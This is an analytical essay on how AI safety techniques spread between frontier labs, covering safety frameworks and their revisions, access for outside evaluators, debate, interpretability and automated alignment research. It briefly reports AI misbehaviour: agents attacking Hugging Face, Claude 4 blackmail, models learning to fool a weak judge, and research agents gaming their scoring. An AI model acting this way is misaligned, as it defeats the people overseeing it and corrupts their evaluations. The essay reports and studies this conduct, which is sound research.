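Labs learn something about one another's safeguards from system cards, although the cards usually give more detail on how well a safeguard performed than on how to build it. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models with stronger protections against helping people make biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, explain that none of the three labs could rule out this kind of misuse from its own tests. The timing suggests that the protections spread rapidly, but the system cards don't establish that one lab copied another, and the labs may have faced the same problem at the same time.

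Released code gives a rival more to work with. Google published its SynthID method for watermarking text, with the code, in October 2024, and Anthropic based its own watermark on it in August 2026, an unusually clear case of one frontier lab using another's safety technique. Anthropic acted when European law required a watermark, so the 22-month gap is weak evidence of how long the technical work took.

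In October 2025, Anthropic also released Petri, a tool that uses AI models to hold test conversations with another model and look for misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used an early version to help test Claude. A rival lab could run Petri on its own models without telling anyone, so public statements are a poor guide to how widely labs use it.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved, and they published the results on 27 August. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* summarises the results. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially a willingness to help with misuse. OpenAI found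 that Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but did less well against jailbreaks.

Through the exchange, each company learned about faults its own tests might have missed. Both said their newer models had improved, but neither showed that the exchange was the cause. Even with a list of faults, a lab must still work out how to train them away.

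The exchange continued despite a commercial dispute. That August, Anthropic stopped OpenAI from using Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using its coding tools before the release of GPT-5. Anthropic made an exception for evaluation and safety work, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*. The two companies evidently saw some safety testing as separate from their competition for customers.

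The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, provides another channel. In 2024 it published an analysis of what companies' safety frameworks had in common. Its members have also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. They share much of this privately, so outsiders can't easily tell whether one member has changed a model because of something it learned from another.

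Staff who change jobs can carry the details that papers omit. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff through public information. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Most of them probably did not work on alignment, and changing jobs doesn't prove that they took a technique with them. But a researcher who has seen an approach fail can warn a new employer not to repeat it, without taking any code or documents.

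Secrecy might even increase this movement. Zeki's founder says DeepMind's recruitment worsened at about the time it tightened its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers suggest the rules made the lab less attractive to people who care about research. People also left because of pay, low morale and the prospect of shares in companies about to go public.

### The spread of safety frameworks

The spread of frontier safety frameworks is easier to trace than the spread of training methods, because companies publish the frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By November 2025, Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. More than half had done so in 2025.

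At most five of the twelve companies therefore had a framework by the end of 2024. The sixth framework came at least 15 months after the first, and all twelve companies had one within 26 months of the first, which would put the spread rate *β* at roughly 1 to 2 a year. But copying was not the only cause of the spread. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a group of the companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and that deadline probably led many of them to publish sooner. Neither DeepSeek nor Mistral was on the November 2025 list.

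Safety frameworks spread more widely than the best practices in them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that the median company was furthest behind its peers' best practices on governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that combined all of those practices would score 75% on governance, while the median company scored 20%. Secrecy can't explain this gap, since the frameworks are public.

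A good score also doesn't prove good conduct. Stelling and her co-authors assessed what companies wrote, and acknowledge that this may not reflect what the companies do. A company could publish a strict framework and ignore it, or take precautions that it never writes down. Counting frameworks shows how many companies have published one, which is weaker evidence of what labs do than a record of the steps each lab took before a release.

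Companies also revise their frameworks without fully explaining the changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions and checked each change against the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Eight revisions came with an account, and they contained 392 material changes. For 64% of these changes, a reader could not learn from the account both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the account mentioned neither the commitment nor its general type.

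Google DeepMind, for example, defined one threshold partly by whether a model could double the pace of AI research. It later removed the number, though its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic published marked-up copies for five of seven revisions to its policy, but not for the largest. xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions.

Across twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share falls to just under half if the 173 commitments that companies added are counted as changes. The companies' accounts of the revisions did not identify 70% of the changes that loosened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu does not infer that companies hid the changes on purpose. He was the only person who classified the changes. Language models did the first pass and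 the checks, and they disagreed fairly often about whether an account had announced a change.

When companies don't explain their revisions, peers that want to learn from them have more trouble telling a sensible correction from a retreat. Weaker commitments can also spread. Stelling and her co-authors note that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Such a company might relax a rule because a rival has, which would give other companies a reason to do the same.

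### What outside researchers cannot test

Independent testers often share a single connection to a new model and soon reach its usage limit, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some have had only days to test a model before its release, where they previously had weeks. A usage limit matters most when a fault is rare. If a model misbehaves in one answer out of 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which takes a month at 1,000 answers a day.

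Labs give outside testers access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that testers therefore have to keep good relations with the companies. Strauss and colleagues say that companies also often tightly restrict what their university partners can see and require approval before the partners publish.

Few safety findings seem to need a frontier model, so limited access probably delays the findings themselves less than it delays evidence that they apply to a lab's own model. A lab won't know whether a new training method works on its model until somebody tests it there. Outsiders can't do that without the training data and code, so the method goes untested until one of the lab's employees takes an interest.

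Labs have begun to let a few outsiders in. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and about as much access to internal systems as its own risk assessment staff have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can publish their findings without approval, although Anthropic can remove narrowly defined information. They have no access to customer data or the design of the models. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need permission to publish.

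This arrangement helps METR find faults, which is different from letting outsiders try out new training methods. It may also do little to spread knowledge between labs. Labs worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a proposal to stop anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Evaluators who worked at several labs would be well placed to notice when a safeguard that worked at one was missing from another.

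Getting access to a lab's information can take outside researchers longer than planned. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating but needed six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps. It also removed non-public information from their report. The researchers changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They also admitted considering that the report might discourage other companies from inviting them in.

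### When outside work gets in

Outsiders' ideas can still reach products quickly. Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) in May 2023. It trains a model on people's preferences as RLHF does, but without a separate model to predict those preferences, which makes it simpler and cheaper. The French company Mistral used DPO in its Mixtral model seven months later, and Meta did so in Llama 3 after 11 months. Both companies published their models' weights. Bengio and colleagues say closed developers too frequently adopt techniques from open models.

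Inoculation prompting came into use even faster, but two Anthropic researchers worked on one of the first papers about it. They could explain the method to colleagues and try it on Claude, so it was only partly outside research.

An idea can also reach people inside a lab and go no further. Current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and reading those steps helps developers notice bad intentions. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that let models reason longer while writing down less. Mikita Balesni, an OpenAI researcher, shared a link to it with about two dozen colleagues, including the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni had written a similar proposal with others and discussed it with a senior executive and a board member, according to The Wall Street Journal's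 *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The idea therefore took only weeks or months to reach the right people. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree that the whole industry, including OpenAI, needs to commit to keeping models monitorable, but that agreement falls short of an actual commitment.

OpenAI then fired Balesni and two other safety researchers after investigating a leak. The company says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. The three deny sharing anything confidential with outsiders and say they had been pushing for more cooperation on safety between companies. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. If he is right, outside researchers will find it harder to reach the people who could use their ideas, whether or not the three leaked anything.

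Many outside researchers respond to this secrecy by joining a lab. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim describes economists and philosophers leaving universities for AI companies, and suggests that access may tempt them even more than money. An alignment researcher who does the same can test ideas on one company's models, but may no longer be free to discuss those ideas with other companies.

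### Do capability methods spread faster?

Capability methods, which make models better at tasks, seem to spread between labs faster than safety methods. The times in the table start at the first public release or publication, but their end points vary.

| Method | First public | Later use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (OpenAI) | September 2024 | Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Anthropic had all released one by February 2025 | 5 months |
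| DPO (Stanford) | May 2023 | Mistral, December 2023; Meta, April 2024 | 7 and 11 months |
| Safety frameworks (Anthropic) | September 2023 | The sixth company, in 2025 | At least 15 months |
| Sycophancy tests (mostly Anthropic) | October 2023 | OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was adding such tests | 19 months |
| Text watermark (Google) | October 2024 | Anthropic, August 2026 | 22 months |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem step by step before they answer. OpenAI explained little about how it trained its first one and hid most of the model's reasoning from users, yet four competitors had their own within five months. They could see from the release that the approach worked and that customers would want it. Some had probably been working on similar ideas already, in which case their speed was partly due to their own earlier research.

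Open models also soon match the performance of leading closed ones. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year in 2025, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimated it at about four months in 2026. But an open model's developer may have caught up by using a different method, or by training on the closed model's answers, so a four-month lag doesn't mean that secret methods leak in four months.

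Five cases can't establish a general difference. They are in the table because their dates are known, and reasoning models were unusually successful. A capability method that a lab has kept secret would not appear in the table. DPO is also hard to classify as alignment or capability work, since it is an alignment technique that improves products, and it spread almost as fast as reasoning models.

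A fairer comparison would follow every safety and capability method that labs introduced in one year. Researchers could also measure safety the way they measure the gap between open and closed models. If one lab's model resisted 95% of a fixed set of attacks, they could record how long each other lab took to match it. Outside testers would have to run the same attacks on every lab's models and keep the attacks private so nobody could train on them.

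There is still good reason to expect safety methods to spread more slowly than capability methods. A lab can see a competitor's capability gains in benchmark scores and in its own lost customers, but it may not notice when a competitor's model becomes more honest.

### When secrecy protects people

Publishing a safeguard in full can help people defeat it. An attacker who had the classifier that screens a model's answers could try thousands of prompts against it without the lab noticing. It is also dangerous to publish a flaw in a rival's product before the rival has fixed it, so DeepMind's policy of warning the affected company first is reasonable. Published tests can also lose their value. Cisco's chief AI scientist told Axios that when every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may have been training on it.

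In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, argued more broadly that the company had been wrong to share its research so widely, because AI would eventually become too powerful for openness to be wise. His argument applies mainly to methods that make models more capable. It is a weak reason to withhold a test for flattery or a way to make a model more honest, since neither would help an attacker much.

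The hardest cases involve information that matters for both competition and safety. Labs guard the designs of their models especially closely, and even METR's staff at Anthropic can't see them. But a model's design can determine whether it writes down its reasoning. If one lab adopted a design that made reasoning harder to read, others might have to rebuild safeguards that depend on reading it. Secrecy could keep outside researchers from learning in time that those safeguards needed replacing.

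Because there are so few frontier labs, they could share sensitive information without publishing it. A lab that discovered a dangerous jailbreak could send ten others the details and a tested fix on the same day. Nobody could send a message like that to thousands of hospitals and keep it private. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have an organisation suited to this kind of sharing. They hope to launch a joint standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that it would set benchmarks for the companies' safety commitments and help developers test models before release.

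Competition law might hinder cooperation between labs. Lawyers have warned that American courts could treat coordination between large labs as an illegal restriction of output, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked the government to consider an exemption for safety work, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane thinks the companies don't need one. The warning seems more relevant to an agreement to slow development than to sharing a fix for a jailbreak.

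A private arrangement would also exclude other labs and outside researchers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, fears that the leading labs could use safety standards to protect their lead. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to be responsible for its own products. If the three founders shared techniques only with one another, they might adopt each other's work within weeks, while Meta, Cohere and independent researchers waited for a paper.

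## The years before there is anything to adopt

A lab can't adopt an idea until someone has turned it into a method that works on a model like its own. For some alignment ideas, this stage has taken most of a decade. Debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, dates from 2018 and still doesn't appear in the labs' public accounts of how they train their products. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, took nearly eight years to go from early research on image recognisers to documented use in a pre-release check. The number of labs has little direct effect on how long this takes. Chipmaking also has only a few leading firms, and they waited about 12 years for a new kind of transistor and more than 30 for a new way of printing circuits.

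### Debate since 2018

In debate, two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws, so that the judge can settle questions the judge couldn't answer alone.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in May 2018. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains, they proved that if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can answer any question in a class called PSPACE, which covers problems that a computer could solve with modest memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. The judge needs little time because the debaters narrow the dispute. If one side claims that a billion-step calculation gives a certain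 result, the other says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after about 30 rounds the judge has only one step to check.

The proposal's main experiment used images of handwritten digits, not language. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of an image, and its accuracy rose from 59% to 89% when two debaters chose the pixels.

By 2020, researchers running debates between people had found a serious flaw in the method, the *obfuscated argument* problem. A dishonest debater can give a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. The honest debater then can't say which half of the argument is wrong, so the debate can't narrow down to the mistake. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits later progress on this problem to the 2025 prover-estimator protocol, in which one system breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates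 how likely each is to be true.

Experiments with language came later still. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trace them.

| Date | Result | Remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Short debates between people did not help judges answer questions about a text | Judges gained nothing |
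| 2023 | Debates helped when skilled people argued about a text hidden from the judge | GPT-4 was not a good enough debater |
| 2024 | Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges | Results were mixed when the debaters had no hidden text |
| 2024 | Training models to debate made judges more accurate | The models argued for assigned answers and did not produce their own |
| August 2026 | Debate reduced cheating during training | Critics could still fool the judge unless researchers limited them |

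The August 2026 result is the closest debate has come to practical use. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult maths problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without debate, the judge read each solution and rewarded it if it seemed correct. The model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also criticised each solution before the judge decided. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model kept its gains.

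Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary, reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on the answers. Debate's stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a lab with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and needs a method that doesn't lose accuracy if training continues too long.

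Debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Capping attacks at 150 words fixed this, but the cap may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think critics would probably fool the judge by default without such restrictions, and they cite a similar study in which critics did so with spurious objections. It's also unclear whether the method works outside maths, where correct answers are harder to establish and debate would be most useful.

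How well debate works also depends on the judge. Carro and colleagues had 507 people judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, and arranged for about half to start with a false belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single AI adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer, did not help. This is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%.

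Weaker AI judges did not benefit consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Training requires so many judgments (Kenton and colleagues sampled their judge eight times for every attempt) that a lab would have to use AI judges for most of them.

The theory also has a gap, because most proofs about debate cover what perfect players could achieve, while a lab needs to know what training will teach its model. Eight and a half years after debate was first proposed, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on supervising more capable systems should put learning at its centre.

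Researchers therefore spent much of the first five years waiting for models that could argue well enough, and even GPT-4 did not in 2023. They spent the later years repairing the theory and finding rules under which training doesn't teach the critic to cheat. No lab could have avoided the wait for better models by deciding faster, but more money or people might have shortened the later work.

### Interpretability from image recognisers to audits

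Interpretability researchers look for *features*, patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a curve in a picture or a mention of a particular bridge. In 2017, researchers at Google published detailed pictures of what the parts of an image recogniser respond to. The next obstacle was that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers showed in small models how this can happen. A model can store more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons.

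*Sparse autoencoders* offered a way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. In October 2023 Anthropic used one on a tiny one-layer language model. By May 2024 it had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, but it had not yet found a task for which features worked better than simpler tools.

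In September 2025, Anthropic reported using interpretability tests in its pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so the researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition and checked whether the model behaved worse. The report came 23 months after the work on the tiny model and seven years and ten months after the 2017 pictures.

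The useful methods were not necessarily the ones that took so long to develop. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about this audit and his own team's plans, Nanda (2025) said that simple *steering*, which adds or subtracts a chosen pattern in the model's activity, had worked better than complex methods. The probe in Anthropic's January 2026 classifiers is also simple. Researchers first described linear probes in 2016, so a lab mainly needed a reason to use them rather than a scientific breakthrough.

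Neel Nanda leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which moved away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in stages. In April 2024, the team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study their basic science (Nanda, 2024, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*). In March 2025, the team reported disappointing results and gave SAE research lower priority (*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*). One test compared detectors built on a few SAE features with ordinary linear probes. The researchers had hoped the SAE-based detectors would work better on unfamiliar cases, but they did not.

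Critics replied that this tested a particular theory about detectors, and that its failure was weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in general. The team nevertheless cut back further, and by December 2025 it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and was choosing problems on which it could measure progress with current systems. The researchers dropped their most ambitious goal but kept their skills and tools, and Google DeepMind describes the new scope as broad enough to include much work outside traditional interpretability.

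Dropping a method after 11 months of poor results can shorten the overall lag by freeing researchers to move to something better, or lengthen it if the method needed ten more years. Nobody could tell in 2025 which was true of sparse autoencoders.

### What the chipmakers were waiting for

By the 2010s only a few companies could make the most advanced computer chips, and three of them, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, still do. Two of their technologies show how long the lag can still be in an industry with so few adopters.

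The first is the *FinFET*, a type of transistor. A transistor is a tiny switch, and as engineers shrank the older flat kind, more current leaked through when it was off. A FinFET reduces the leak by raising the channel into a thin fin and wrapping the controlling electrode around it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, demonstrated FinFETs in the late 1990s. Intel announced mass production in May 2011, and Samsung and TSMC had followed by 2015.

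Chipmakers spent part of the wait learning to make billions of nearly identical fins. They could also put off the switch because they kept finding ways to improve flat transistors, first by straining the silicon and then by using better insulating materials. They switched when these improvements were running out. An AI lab with a workable post-training method may likewise see little reason to replace it until it fails.

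The second technology is *extreme-ultraviolet lithography* (EUV), which prints circuits using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres instead of 193. Japanese researchers produced the first images in the mid-1980s, and volume production began in 2019.

Physics caused most of this delay. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror loses about 30% of the light, leaving less than 3% after ten mirrors, so the source must be extremely bright. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, produces the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second. It spent years making this source bright and reliable enough for a factory.

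| | FinFET | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstrations | Late 1990s | Mid-1980s |
| First volume use among the three firms | Intel, announced 2011 | Samsung and TSMC, 2019 |
| Last of the three firms | 2015 | Intel, 2023 |
| Wait before the first firm | About 12 years | About 33 years |
| Spread to the others | About 4 years | About 4 years |

If all three firms had adopted each technology at the same moment, the total would have fallen from about 16 years to 12 for FinFETs, and from about 37 to 33 for EUV.

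Concentration among chipmakers may still have helped EUV indirectly. Intel led a group of companies that began paying American national laboratories to develop it in 1997, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to invest in ASML and help fund its research. Thousands of small chipmakers would have struggled to organise this. A few AI labs could share the cost of difficult alignment research in the same way. But the chipmakers expected to earn the money back by selling better chips, and labs could not expect that from a method that only made models safer.

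### Do labs favour work they can use now?

If labs put their researchers on problems that yield results quickly, they may adopt short-term techniques rapidly and leave harder ones at an early stage of research for longer. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, argues that something like this happened to debate. Around 2018, Irving favoured debate, Christiano iterated amplification and Jan Leike recursive reward modelling, all of them proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than people. According to the essay, their engineering work immediately diverged from these theories and went into RLHF, much as it would have if they had only wanted to make models more capable.

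This is plausible, but the author now favours more theoretical research and is openly angry with the labs. The detour also helped debate, because debate needed language models that could follow instructions and argue. Google DeepMind's interpretability team now prefers problems with quick feedback, but Google DeepMind also ran the 2026 debate experiment, which had no immediate use in a product.

A count of conference papers seems to show a much larger shift. The count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a November study of how AI research treats harm to Black people. *Agent foundations* is theoretical research on what it means for an artificial agent to have goals, hold beliefs and make decisions. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Over the same period, the share for interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% to 32.5%, while the share for attacks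 on models, defences, alignment training and similar work rose from 18% to 60%.

Silva used language models to classify 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Silva defined safety papers as those on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. This excluded most work on fairness and on the ordinary reliability of narrower systems.

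The fall from 17.6% to 0.6% looks dramatic mainly because the field grew. In 2020 the count included only 34 safety papers, six of them on agent foundations, so reclassifying one would have changed the share by three percentage points. In 2025 it included 1,282, about eight of them on agent foundations. The number of agent foundations papers rose slightly, although their share of all papers at these conferences roughly halved, from about 0.09% to 0.04%.

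The count also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. Much agent foundations research appears on forums and the websites of small institutes, so conferences are a poor place to look for it. The study doesn't identify which papers came from frontier labs. University researchers may have moved to language models because the models became cheap to study, or because theory no longer seemed to apply to systems that engineers build largely by trial and error.

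The count shows that nearly all the growth was in work that researchers can test on existing models, but it doesn't show that labs drew researchers away from theory. If the eventual solution depends on theory, 38 times as many safety papers may bring it hardly any closer.

### Can AI researchers shorten this stage?

AI systems that do alignment research could shorten this stage even without more human researchers. The best evidence so far is an August 2026 experiment that Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran through a fellowship programme at Anthropic and reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

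They chose ten faults that researchers can already measure, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each fault, five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on a single chip. The agents could see one another's results and had up to 48 hours.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents also took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. But the researchers each had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' score was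 the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably benefited from luck.

In a separate run that was closer to a lab's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This early version had not been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it scored 65% on an audit covering the ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

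The comparison favors the agent because it was trying to raise its score on this audit, while Anthropic had to prepare the model for everything its customers might do. The early version had also already received some training on alignment-related data. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a lab would need to know before relying on it.

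Even so, 60 hours is much shorter than the four to six months Anthropic took to get its fixes for Claude 4's blackmail to users. If Anthropic spent much of that time finding a method, agents could save months on the next fault of this kind.

The speed depends on having a quick, trustworthy test. A hundred half-hour attempts take about two days. If each attempt took a week because the fault appeared only during long tasks, a hundred would take nearly two years unless the lab ran many at once. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to slow the agents in this way. They also excluded research on supervising systems more capable than people, including debate, because nobody has a reliable score for it.

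Agents may also exploit the tests they do have. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), most often when an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. The monitor was an AI model, so the true number could be higher.

Three months earlier, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, had explained why success on measurable faults might not carry over to the whole problem. It assumes that the agents are not deliberately sabotaging the research, and focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding how much to infer from a good test result about a model's behaviour in the real world. If people train agents by approving work that looks right, the remaining errors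 will be the ones people are worst at noticing.

Another such task is combining evidence. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and that assumption is the only source of error, the chance is still 20%. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share more assumptions than human researchers do. They can also produce far more studies for people to check.

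Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, who proposed debate in 2018, argue that debate can't yet solve this because existing versions have no good way to recombine uncertain claims whose errors are related. A lab could therefore use agents to produce fixes in days and still need years to learn how far to trust the safety case built on them.

Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, and human alignment research has many of the same weaknesses. But their argument doesn't conflict with Chen and colleagues' results, which concern faults that people already know how to measure. To test the harder part, Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from a finished research project that was not in their training data, then checking whether the agents' conclusions are as sound as the original researchers'.
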